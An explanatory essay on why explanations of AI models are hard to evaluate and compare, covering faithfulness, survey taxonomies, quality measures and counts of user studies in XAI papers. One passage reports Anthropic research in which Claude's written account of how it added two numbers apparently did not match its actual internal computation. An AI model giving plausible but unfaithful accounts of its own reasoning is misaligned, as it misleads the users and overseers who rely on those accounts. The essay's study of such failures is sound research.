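# Why explanations of AI models are hard to compare across applications

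## What an explanation of a model claims, and how it can mislead

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds methods for showing why an AI model gave a particular output. These methods produce explanations, such as a heatmap over a medical scan or the list of reasons in a letter refusing a loan. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives some typical uses. A clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer wants to know what led a model into an error. Lenders in the United States have a legal duty to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. All of these uses depend on the explanation being true of the model, but it may well be false, and nobody may notice.

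### The model, and why it is hard to read

For most purposes, a model is a function f. It takes an input x, such as a photograph (a grid of pixel values) or a loan application (a row of numbers), and returns an output f(x), such as the label "bird" or a probability of default. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write e for an explanation method. A local explanation, e(f(x)), accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation, e(f), describes the model as a whole. If people cannot read the model itself, a separate procedure has to produce the explanation afterwards, and the explanation is called post-hoc.

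f is hard to understand, even though anyone who has the model's file can look at every number in it, because no person chose those numbers for a reason. Developers design the training procedure, which then adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". There are also a great many numbers, and they depend on each other.

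Barez and colleagues report that individual artificial neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human eye, which researchers call polysemanticity. They contrast this with a hypothetical neuron that responds strongly to the word "blue" and to nothing else, and that pushes the model's outputs towards or away from blue things when it is turned up or down. It would be fair to label that neuron "blue". Real neurons are easy to inspect but are often the wrong units to name, so inspecting them one at a time will not make a network readable. Any explanation short enough for a person to follow therefore leaves out most of the computation, and explanation methods differ in what they keep.

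### The forms an explanation can take

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. A common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The scores indicate which parts of the input matter but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not how the model uses them.

A rationale is a subset of the input presented, without scores, as the reason for the output. For example, it might be the four or five words of a film review that supposedly led a classifier to call it negative. Developers often make a rationale by running a feature attribution and keeping only the highest-scoring parts of the input.

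Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Such an explanation can be true and still omit what matters most. In a scenario from *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), a woman earning €50,000 learns that she would have got the loan on €100,000, but not that a man would have got it on €50,000.

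Internal features and circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies what happens between a model's input and output. "Feature" has a different sense here, meaning a pattern in the model's internal activity, often a direction in activation space, that tracks a concept and affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. A circuit is a part of the model's computation, drawn as a graph of such features or of larger components, with arrows showing the flow of information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from the company's own Claude models. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found that it activated an internal feature for Texas on the way to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

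A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. The same Anthropic article has an example of this too. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly, and its account of how it did so was the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The circuit looked quite different. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. Claude's account is a good description of how to add, and apparently a false description of what the model had just done. ("Apparently", because Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artifacts of its own.)

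### Faithfulness and plausibility

The addition example shows the difference between two properties that are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness has many other names in the literature, including fidelity and correctness.

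The way a system is built can make its explanations plausible without making them faithful to the model. Suppose a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator will learn to write similar explanations, which are likely to sound plausible, but nothing in the training ties them to what the classifier does. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. For that judge, a convincing but false explanation may be worse than any other kind.

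An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its own. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that explains a text classifier using heatmaps over words. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and do better at their task, because the highlighting indicates whether the classifier is right. But none of the heatmaps has anything to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

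Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either, because they could only tell if they already understood the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", that claim also needs checking. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models. Researchers had read these weights as a direct record of which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

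Definitions of faithfulness differ. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues require an explanation to represent the model's behaviour for a particular input. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may use radically different computations, one of them perhaps relying on a brittle shortcut. The shortcut would presumably show up on some input, but maybe not on one that anybody has tried. An account of which inputs sway the output could be accurate for both models without revealing the difference between their computations.

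According to Jacovi and Goldberg, part of the literature closes the gap between behaviour and reasoning by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, evidence about behaviour is also evidence about reasoning. But the assumption seems false in general. Without it, a test on inputs and outputs can show that an explanation is wrong about behaviour, but not that it is right about reasoning. When two papers both report that a method is "faithful", it is worth checking whether each means faithful to the model's behaviour or to its reasoning.

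Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will diverge from the model on some input, and a critic can always find such an input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. This seems right, but it makes faithfulness harder to measure because it requires a scale, which they left to the field as an open challenge.

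### Four cases behind one heatmap

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, illustrates the difficulty with a photograph of a bird. A model labels the photograph "This is a bird", and an explanation method (such as GradCAM, which makes heatmaps for image classifiers) marks the regions that supposedly decided the label. The model may rely on something that shouldn't decide the label, and, separately, the explanation method may misidentify what the model relied on.

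Suppose a sound model relies on the bird, while a flawed one relies on the branch because most of the birds in its training photographs were sitting on branches.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model (relies on the bird) | Heatmap marks the bird | Heatmap marks something else |
| Flawed model (relies on the branch) | Heatmap marks the branch | Heatmap may mark the bird |

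A heatmap alone doesn't show whether the model and the explanation method work. If it marks the bird, both may work, or both may have failed in ways that cancel out. If it marks the branch, the explanation method may be broken, or the heatmap may accurately show that the model relies on the branch. Nauta and colleagues compare the second case to "garbage in, garbage out", because a model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations and a faithful explanation shows them. A developer who discards the method because its heatmaps look silly may therefore miss evidence of a real fault in the model.

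The table is simplified, because an unfaithful explanation can also mark the bird when the model is sound. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without identifying objects. Such a heatmap would outline the bird whatever the classifier was doing. A heatmap that marks the bird therefore fits three of the four cases and rules out only a flawed model with a faithful explanation. That is a weak basis for trust, but people tend to treat it as a strong one, especially a system's developers, who hope the heatmap will mark the bird.

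### Why there is no answer key

Measuring a model's accuracy is easier than checking whether an explanation of the model is correct. To find out how often a bird classifier is right, one collects photographs, has people label them, and counts how often the classifier's answers match the labels. The labels are the ground truth, an independently known right answer. For an explanation, the ground truth would be a record of what the model actually relied on. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that having this record would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply.

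Jacovi and Goldberg advise against evaluating faithfulness by scoring heatmaps against the region of the photograph that people mark as the part that should matter. The marks record what a person would use, so the score tends to reflect how plausible a heatmap looks. It is least informative when the model is wrong, which is when someone most needs to know why. A heatmap that correctly showed the model relying on the branch would score very badly.

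Circuits look like a more promising source of an answer key, since a complete account of the internal computation would be one. The Dallas experiment shows that researchers can test pieces of such an account by intervening on the model, which gives better evidence than inspection. But these accounts are rarely complete, and for now they need checking like any other explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that this branch also lacks accepted measures of faithfulness or completeness, and that it is hard to tell an accurate account of the computation from a story that the researchers have imposed on it.

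### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they evaluate explanations indirectly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts these evaluation methods into three levels, and this scheme is still among the most common in the literature.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, doctors make diagnoses in the experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim say such experiments should also measure how much human-written explanations help, for comparison.

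Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simplified one. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, rather than people, to judge the quality of an explanation. The formula might count how many features the explanation mentions, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something that matters to them.

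Each level takes fewer resources than the one before it but is further removed from the people who have to use the explanation. The levels do not correspond neatly to faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's random-word heatmaps could pass an application-grounded test, since users would perform better with them. An explanation can also be short but false. Formulas do have one advantage for measuring faithfulness, since they can compare an explanation with the model's own responses without relying on human opinion.

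Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples), when both count as "sparse". As a remedy, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did on that task with that method, such as how well doctors identified pneumonia patients under 30 with the help of a small decision tree. Researchers could then look for patterns and predict which methods would suit a new problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell needs its own experiment in a real application.

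Three questions follow. Does the literature contain measures for comparing the quality of explanations across applications? How do surveys classify explanation techniques, and do their categories agree? Why are explanations that look sound sometimes wrong about the model?

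## How surveys classify explanation techniques and quality criteria

Filling in Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposed table requires an agreed list of explanation methods for its columns and agreed criteria for a good result. Researchers have tried to supply one or the other in many surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 of these surveys in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that most of the existing taxonomies were shallow or confined to one subfield, and that some served mainly to organize a survey's chapters. The more detailed taxonomies each contained distinctions that the others lacked.

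### The usual axes

Most surveys sort explanation methods along some of the same axes. One axis separates models that people can read from models that need a post-hoc explanation. A scoring sheet or a small decision tree is its own explanation (in the notation of Nauta and colleagues, e = f). The boundary depends partly on the reader. Schwalbe and Finzel call a model inherently interpretable if it needs no additional method to explain it, unless its structure is too complex for the person reading it, so a decision tree with ten thousand nodes may not qualify. Nauta and colleagues add a category for models that learn from example explanations to output an explanation as well as a prediction.

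Surveys also classify techniques by scope, which is local or global. A 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, whose scheme Nauta and colleagues adopt, combines scope with readability into four types of problem. Model explanation means building a readable model that imitates the whole black box; model inspection means showing a particular property of the black box; outcome explanation means explaining a single prediction; and transparent box design means building a model that is readable from the start. A set of local explanations can form a global one, as Nauta and colleagues point out, so scope depends partly on how someone uses a method.

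Methods also differ in what they need from the model. Model-agnostic methods only need to give the model inputs and read its outputs, so they work on any model. Others need the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes) or its internal activity, so they work only on certain types of model, mostly neural networks.

Surveys also sort explanation techniques by the form of their output and the type of data the model uses. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 14 forms, including decision rules, heatmaps, plots and text, and they record whether the model works on images, tables, text, graphs, video, time series or the user–item matrices used in recommender systems. Dembinsky and colleagues use five forms: feature attributions, concept explanations (human-readable ideas found in the model's internal activity), example explanations, white-box surrogates (simple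 models that approximate the original model) and natural-language explanations. They leave out the type of data because most measures of explanation quality do not depend on it.

### One technique, several categories

The same technique can fall into different categories depending on the survey. LIME, a 2016 method, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, fits a simple model to those outputs, and reports the simple model's weights as importance scores. Nauta and colleagues classify methods by the format of their output and deliberately ignore how they construct it. They cite LIME under "feature importance" for its scores and under "localization" because it can also present a set of image patches. Dembinsky and colleagues count it as both a feature attribution and a white-box surrogate. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a scheme from the US defence research agency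 DARPA in which "model induction" covers any method that infers a readable stand-in from a model's inputs and outputs, which seems to include LIME. None of these placements is wrong, but a count of "surrogate methods" in the literature would depend a good deal on the scheme used.

The two surveys classify counterfactual explanations differently. Dembinsky and colleagues put them under example explanations, next to prototypes. Nauta and colleagues give them no category, reasoning that a counterfactual answers a different type of question but does so in one of the existing formats. They instead include a quality criterion called "contrastivity", which can apply to any explanation and covers how well it answers "why not?" and "what if?" questions.

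A language model's chain of thought is hard to place on even the simplest-looking axis, which separates built-in explanations from post-hoc ones. Nobody built the model to be readable, which suggests "post-hoc", but the model writes the text before its answer. Dembinsky and colleagues class such text with explanations that a model generates jointly with its prediction, as opposed to text that another language model writes afterwards. This puts the chain of thought on the built-in side with a small decision tree, although reading the tree reveals the whole computation and reading the chain of thought may not.

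The table below places five techniques on the usual axes. One of them, integrated gradients, is a feature attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Another, the sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at what activates it.

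| Technique | By design or post-hoc | Scope | Works on | Form of output | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post-hoc | One prediction | Any model | Scores, taken from a simple surrogate | Tables, images, text |
| Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | One prediction | Models with gradients | Scores | Images, tables, text |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Usually one prediction | Any model in principle | An altered input | Mostly tables |
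| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Post-hoc | Both: part of the model, active on some inputs | Neural networks with accessible internals | A labelled internal pattern | Mostly text |
| Chain of thought | Disputed | One prediction | Language models | Text | Text |

### What the placement leaves out

LIME and integrated gradients produce scores that describe different things about the model. Because the two methods occupy almost the same position in this table, a developer might reasonably mistake their scores for competing answers to the same question.

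A LIME explanation is a simple model whose weights are meant to make it behave roughly like the complicated model near a given input. One can test the explanation by generating new inputs nearby, and it is wrong if the simple model doesn't predict what the complicated one does.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the baseline. This holds by construction, apart from numerical error, so an experiment on the model could hardly refute it. People tend to read the heatmap as a stronger claim, that the model relied on the high-scoring pixels. A researcher can test that claim by removing those pixels and checking whether the output changes. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the output may not change if other pixels carry the same information, so even this test is not decisive.

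Counterfactuals are the easiest of the five to check. Someone can enter the altered loan application and see whether the decision changes. If the lender also claims that no smaller change would have worked, finding one that works refutes the claim.

Labelling a feature from a sparse autoencoder involves one claim about what the feature tracks and another about what it does. Examples of the concept that don't activate the feature are evidence against the label. If turning the feature up or down doesn't change the output, that is evidence that the model doesn't use it.

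A chain of thought appears to show the steps a model took to reach its answer. If researchers alter a step and the answer stays the same, that step probably didn't affect the answer. Even if altering the steps does change the answer, the text could still omit something else that influenced it.

The usual classification axes do not capture these differences, so two methods in the same category can still need different tests, and a better score on one test gives no information about performance on the other. The categories are useful for finding methods that would run on a given model and data set, which is mostly what practitioners want from them, but much less useful for deciding whether two explanations compete.

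### Twelve properties and seven criteria

The surveys also classify the criteria for a good explanation. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co". The first six in the table below concern the explanation's content, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user. Dembinsky and colleagues reduce the list to seven criteria that a formula can at least approximate without human participants.

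| Co-12 property | Meaning | Place among the seven criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model | Fidelity |
| Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency, for repeated runs on one model only |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity, which also covers resistance to manipulation |
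| Contrastivity | It sets this output apart from other possible outputs | Plausibility |
| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand | Parsimony |
| Compactness | It is short | Parsimony |
| Composition | It has a clear format and organisation | None |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | None |
| Context | It is relevant to the user's needs | None, though plausibility covers part of it |
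| Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe | Plausibility |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it | None |
| No counterpart | Every input or output gets an explanation | Coverage |
| No counterpart | The method runs quickly and on many models | Efficiency |

Most of this mapping looks like tidying up, but a few of the changes affect which explanations count as good.

Nauta and colleagues summarise correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two because they find them hard to evaluate separately in practice. They concede that the two can differ, as when a heatmap marks only one of several regions that mattered, or marks all of them along with some that did not. A low fidelity score alone does not show which of these problems an explanation has. In *Adequate and fair explanations*, a loan applicant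 is told that her income affected the decision but not that her sex did, so the explanation is correct but badly incomplete.

Nauta and colleagues also divide completeness into output-completeness, which is agreement with the model's predictions, and reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the internal computation the explanation describes. A surrogate trained to copy the model's predictions could score very well on output-completeness without describing any of the reasoning. The word "faithful" is ambiguous in much the same way, because it can refer to behaviour or to reasoning, and the merged criterion doesn't separate the two. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as reflecting the model's "true reasoning", but report that researchers commonly assess it by how well an explanation mimics the model's behaviour.

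Surveys disagree about consistency. For methods that look only at inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues include the requirement that two models with the same output for every input should get the same explanation. They also cite a view that this is desirable even for methods that look inside the model. Dembinsky and colleagues reject any general requirement that different models should get the same explanation, because models can behave alike but work quite differently inside. If the requirement applied to methods that look inside the model, a method that correctly reported such a difference would score worse on consistency. For explanations of internal reasoning, it therefore seems clearly better not to apply the requirement.

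Nauta and colleagues left out efficiency (running time) because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues include it and found 34 publications proposing ways to measure it. They consider coverage and efficiency a bonus and put fidelity first, since an explanation that need not be correct could be arbitrary.

### The same words for different things

Dembinsky and colleagues compare 30 earlier reviews in a table. Some cover a single application, such as cybersecurity, cardiology or climate science, and others cover one form of explanation, such as counterfactuals or rules. Each review reports between 6 and 86 measures. The two that report 86 are hardly comparable, because Pawlicki and colleagues (2024) looked only at cybersecurity, while Le and colleagues (2023) looked at the measures that 17 software toolkits had implemented.

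For 14 of the 30 surveys, the table gives no quality criteria that the reviewers used to sort their measures. Of the other 16, six use the name "fidelity", five "faithfulness" and three "correctness". These names refer to broadly the same criterion, but some researchers treat completeness as part of fidelity, and others define fidelity as capturing all the information in the model, which makes it nearly the same as completeness. Similarly, what Nauta and colleagues call continuity is "stability" in some schemes and "robustness" in others.

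The opposite problem, using one name for several things, is probably more dangerous because readers get no warning. For example, "complexity" in Quantus, a widely used software toolkit for evaluating explanations, means how many features an explanation relies on. Nauta and colleagues use "covariate complexity" for how hard those features are to understand, and an older scheme by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec uses "algorithmic complexity" for the time a method takes to run. An explanation could be simple in any one of these senses and complex in the others.

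Surveys also name the axes inconsistently. Schwalbe and Finzel use "portability" for whether a method needs access to the model's internals. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec call that "translucency" and use "portability" for the range of models on which a method works. Methods that don't need internal access usually work on a wider range of models, but a method can need that access and still work on many kinds of neural network.

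Researchers define the field's basic terms differently. Nauta and colleagues treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms to include work that uses either term. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, uses "interpretability" for why a model gave an output, in terms of the relation between inputs and outputs, and "explainability" for how the model's internal procedure produced it. For Dembinsky and colleagues, interpretation is something a person does with an explanation after receiving it. They also reserve "explanation" for the procedure that produces a heatmap or text and call the heatmap or text itself the "explanans", whereas Nauta and colleagues use "explanation" for the output.

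Measures of explanation quality are hard to find. Dembinsky and colleagues noticed that researchers usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods, and that there is no shared vocabulary for finding them by keyword. The team therefore searched databases mainly for reviews and then followed the references. Of the 362 publications they included, only 6 came directly from the database search, 39 from manual searching and colleagues' recommendations, and 317 from following references.

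### What grouping the measures achieves

Dembinsky and colleagues sort more than 400 measures from those 362 publications into 41 groups. (The review first appeared in 2025, and its 2026 journal version gives the same numbers of publications and groups.) They label each group by the criteria it serves, the forms of explanation it suits, and how much it interferes with the model, on a five-level scale. Some measures use only the explanation, others also use the model's outputs or internal activity, and others change the input. The most intrusive ones change the model itself or need data and models prepared specially for the test.

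This helps in choosing a measure. For example, a bank with a fixed model in use can rule out any measure that requires retraining it. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, only measures from the first three levels can be used to assess the quality of explanations in a deployed system, while the other two levels are for benchmarking explanation methods in general. They recommend starting from the form of explanation, then picking the criteria that matter most for the purpose, and using several measures together.

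Using several quality criteria makes sense because a useless explanation can score very well on a carefully chosen one. For example, a heatmap that highlights an entire photograph includes everything relevant, and a method that reports the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent, continuous and brief.

The scheme also shows where measures are scarce. Of its 41 groups of measures, 18 aim directly at fidelity and three more do so in part. Twenty-five groups suit feature attributions, while the literature directly supports only two for natural-language explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 more could be adapted, but nobody seems to have tested the adaptations. As a result, very few measures are available for comparing a heatmap with a written explanation.

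However, measures in the same group do not necessarily share a scale. The group for explanation size draws on 51 publications, which variously define size as the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules, the number of features above some threshold, or the file size in bytes. A tree of depth 4 and a 30-kilobyte heatmap both have a parsimony score, but there is no sensible way to say which is more parsimonious.

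Dembinsky and colleagues assign the largest group of measures to both plausibility and fidelity. This group draws on 119 publications that compare explanations with a known answer. In some of these tests, the answer comes from people marking what they consider relevant, and in others it comes from artificial data built so that the relevant features are known. Two papers could therefore report results from the same group of measures even though one tested whether explanations agree with people and the other tested whether they agree with the model.

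Some researchers have combined several scores into one, using weighted sums or harmonic means, but the field has no agreed way to do it. Choosing weights means deciding how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation, and a doctor and a loan applicant may well disagree about that. Few of the measures have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing an explanation's score with that of a random one instead, but a margin over random on medical scans still isn't comparable with one on loan data.

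Different forms of explanation are also hard to compare fairly. Counterfactual methods often search for a small, plausible change to the input, so measuring smallness or plausibility mostly confirms that the search worked. Other kinds of explanation that were not designed to have those properties would be at a disadvantage.

### Adapting the scheme to explanations of uncertainty

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) studies uncertainty attributions, which provide a test of how well the surveys' classification schemes apply to newer kinds of explanation. Uncertainty attributions score each part of the input by how much it contributes to the model's uncertainty, rather than to its prediction. In a medical system, they could show a doctor which part of a patient's record made the diagnosis doubtful.

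Schiller and colleagues run the model many times with random parts of the network switched off, so that its predictions vary. They apply a feature attribution method to each prediction and calculate how much each feature's score varies across the runs. A feature whose score varies a lot counts as a large source of uncertainty.

Schiller and colleagues kept four of the twelve Co-12 properties: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. They left out the other eight because these depend on users or on the application, or raise conceptual problems. Coherence is an example of the last. Some earlier researchers had assumed that features which make a model uncertain should also count against its prediction. Schiller and colleagues give the counterexample of an unusually large house. Its size makes the price estimate uncertain because the model has seen few such houses, but it is also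 the main reason the estimate is high.

The researchers also added their own property, conveyance, which is whether uncertainty they deliberately introduce into a feature shows up in that feature's score. Co-12 worked well as a checklist, but they had to write or adapt a formula for every property they used. "Correctness" here means that replacing the high-scoring features makes the model less uncertain, so a correctness score for an uncertainty attribution is not comparable with one for an ordinary heatmap, even though both fall under the same Co-12 property.

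The result of a single measure can depend heavily on how it is calculated. In one experiment, Schiller and colleagues measured consistency on a data set of wines with 11 features each. They calculated the feature scores for the same wine repeatedly, with different random seeds, and compared the results. For SHAP, a popular attribution method that relies here on random sampling, the explanations were almost perfectly consistent by cosine similarity (based on the angle between two lists of numbers), with an average of 0.964 out of a maximum of 1. When they compared the rank order of the features instead, the average was 0.005 on a scale with the same maximum, which indicates almost no consistency.

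This is probably because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the 11 features. Two nearly even lists point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is high, but tiny random differences can change the ranking. The 0.964 would therefore seriously mislead someone who needs the ranking to decide which feature to investigate first. Schiller and colleagues had expected SHAP to do badly because their way of calculating uncertainty attributions assumes a method without random sampling. The problem was clear in the rank comparison, but SHAP's cosine was only slightly lower than the 0.979 for integrated gradients.

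Their compactness scores are hard to compare across data sets. Compactness is measured as the entropy of the importance scores, which is 0 when a single feature has all the importance and ln(n) when n features share it equally. On the wine data, SHAP scored 2.378, against a maximum of ln(11) ≈ 2.398. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 3.321, against a maximum of about 6.66. Lower is supposed to be better, so the wine explanation has the better raw score. But its importance is spread almost evenly across all 11 features, while the digit explanation is roughly as concentrated as one that divides its importance equally among 28 of the 784 pixels. Dividing each score by its maximum would reverse the order. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether explanations become harder to understand as the number of important features grows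 or as their share of all features grows.

Schiller and colleagues tried two separate measures for only one property, conveyance. The first distorts a feature and checks whether it moves up the ranking of sources of uncertainty. The second compares the explanation's scores with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty should spread through the network. Across the explanations from any one method, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero on both data sets. On the digit images, every method scored below zero on the ranking measure, meaning that distorted patches tended to fall in the ranking. Yet most methods scored close to the maximum of 1 on a version of the second measure, under one of the two ways of estimating uncertainty. The study used small networks and only two data sets, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to larger models. But Schiller and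 colleagues defined the property and chose both measures themselves, so the conditions for agreement ought to have been about as favourable as possible.

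## How published papers evaluate their explanations

Researchers can choose from more than 400 measures but don't have to use any. When they publish a new explanation method, they can measure its faithfulness, test it on people, or just show a few heatmaps that look right. Several teams have counted how often researchers do each. Their figures for tests on people range from 0.7% to 22% of papers, mostly because the teams counted different papers in different ways.

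### Evaluations from 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer science conferences for words such as "explaining" and "interpretable". They read the main text of each relevant paper, but not the appendices, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. In 33% of these, the only evidence was anecdotal, meaning a few examples (possibly hand-picked) of explanations that looked reasonable. Of the 312 papers, 58% contained a quantitative evaluation and 22% contained a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 16 papers (5% of the total).

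The bird photograph illustrates why anecdotal evidence is weak. The share of papers that relied on such evidence fell over the period, while the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews had found much less evaluation of any kind. Nunes and Jannach, for example, found that only 21% of 190 papers from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues conclude that practice is maturing, but concede that their choice of conferences may have raised their figures.

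In their breakdown by criterion, 73 of the papers with a quantitative evaluation (about two in five) measured exactly one of the Co-12 properties, often coherence. Across all the papers, researchers measured coherence and output-completeness most often, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity. An explanation can agree with what people believe (coherence) and with the model's predictions (output-completeness) without reflecting how the model reached its output.

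So "quantitative" evaluations were not necessarily more rigorous than "anecdotal" ones. Scoring heatmaps against regions that people have marked still mostly measures plausibility, although it covers many images and the researcher can't pick the best ones.

Some researchers explained why they did not measure anything. A few offered mathematical arguments instead, and others said their model was interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg think claims of this kind also need checking.

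### Why the counts of user studies differ

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, for titles and abstracts that mention explainable AI or a similar phrase. They found 18,254 papers, then narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts also contained terms for human testing. At least three people scored each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the others, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

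In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers they selected from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They give the period as 2023–2024, although their results also include ICLR 2025. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included a user study.

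| Count | Papers counted | How the team detected a user study | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce an explanation method, at 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | People read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 about explainability, at 3 machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI or similar in the title or abstract | Keyword search of titles and abstracts, then people read the 253 results | 0.7% |

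The choice of conferences, rather than a decline, could explain why the share is 22% in the first row and 11% in the second. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing. In 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to smaller samples from two of those conferences and found shares of 19% at CVPR and 20% at ACL. The two counts also cover different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues kept only papers that introduce a method, while roughly a quarter of the 617 papers in the other count mainly analyse existing methods.

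The true share of papers with a human evaluation is at least 0.7%, and probably much higher. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, looking for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Their list doesn't include "study", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 40 participants" and used none of the listed phrases would count as having no human evaluation.

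If the papers in Scopus included user studies at the 11% rate, there would be about 2,000 of them, and the search would have found roughly one in sixteen. These data don't show whether the true number is close to that. Suh and colleagues consider whether their search missed the true number by a factor of ten, and note that the share would still be only 7%. That is a reasonable defence of their broader complaint, but not of their title. Reading a few hundred of the other 18,001 papers, chosen at random, would help estimate how many human evaluations the search missed.

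All 237 on-topic papers that the reviewers read used the vocabulary of human testing, but 109 of them (46%) had no human evaluation. Some of these only compared explanations with labels that people had written earlier, or trained the system on data from people. Others proposed an evaluation framework but did not try it on anyone.

The 128 evaluations also varied in quality. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some evaluations had only two or three experts. Many used college students to judge systems meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that did little more than ask people whether they thought the output was explainable, or compare it with an obviously bad alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. All three counts would include these as user studies.

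How much a missing user study matters depends on what the paper claims. A claim that a heatmap will help radiologists has to be tested with radiologists. If the paper claims only that the heatmap is faithful to the model, asking people what they think of it would not help much. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from most of their criticism when its main aim is scientific understanding, and 19% of the 617 papers they examined are mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Some of the papers without a user study presumably describe work that was not intended for particular users.

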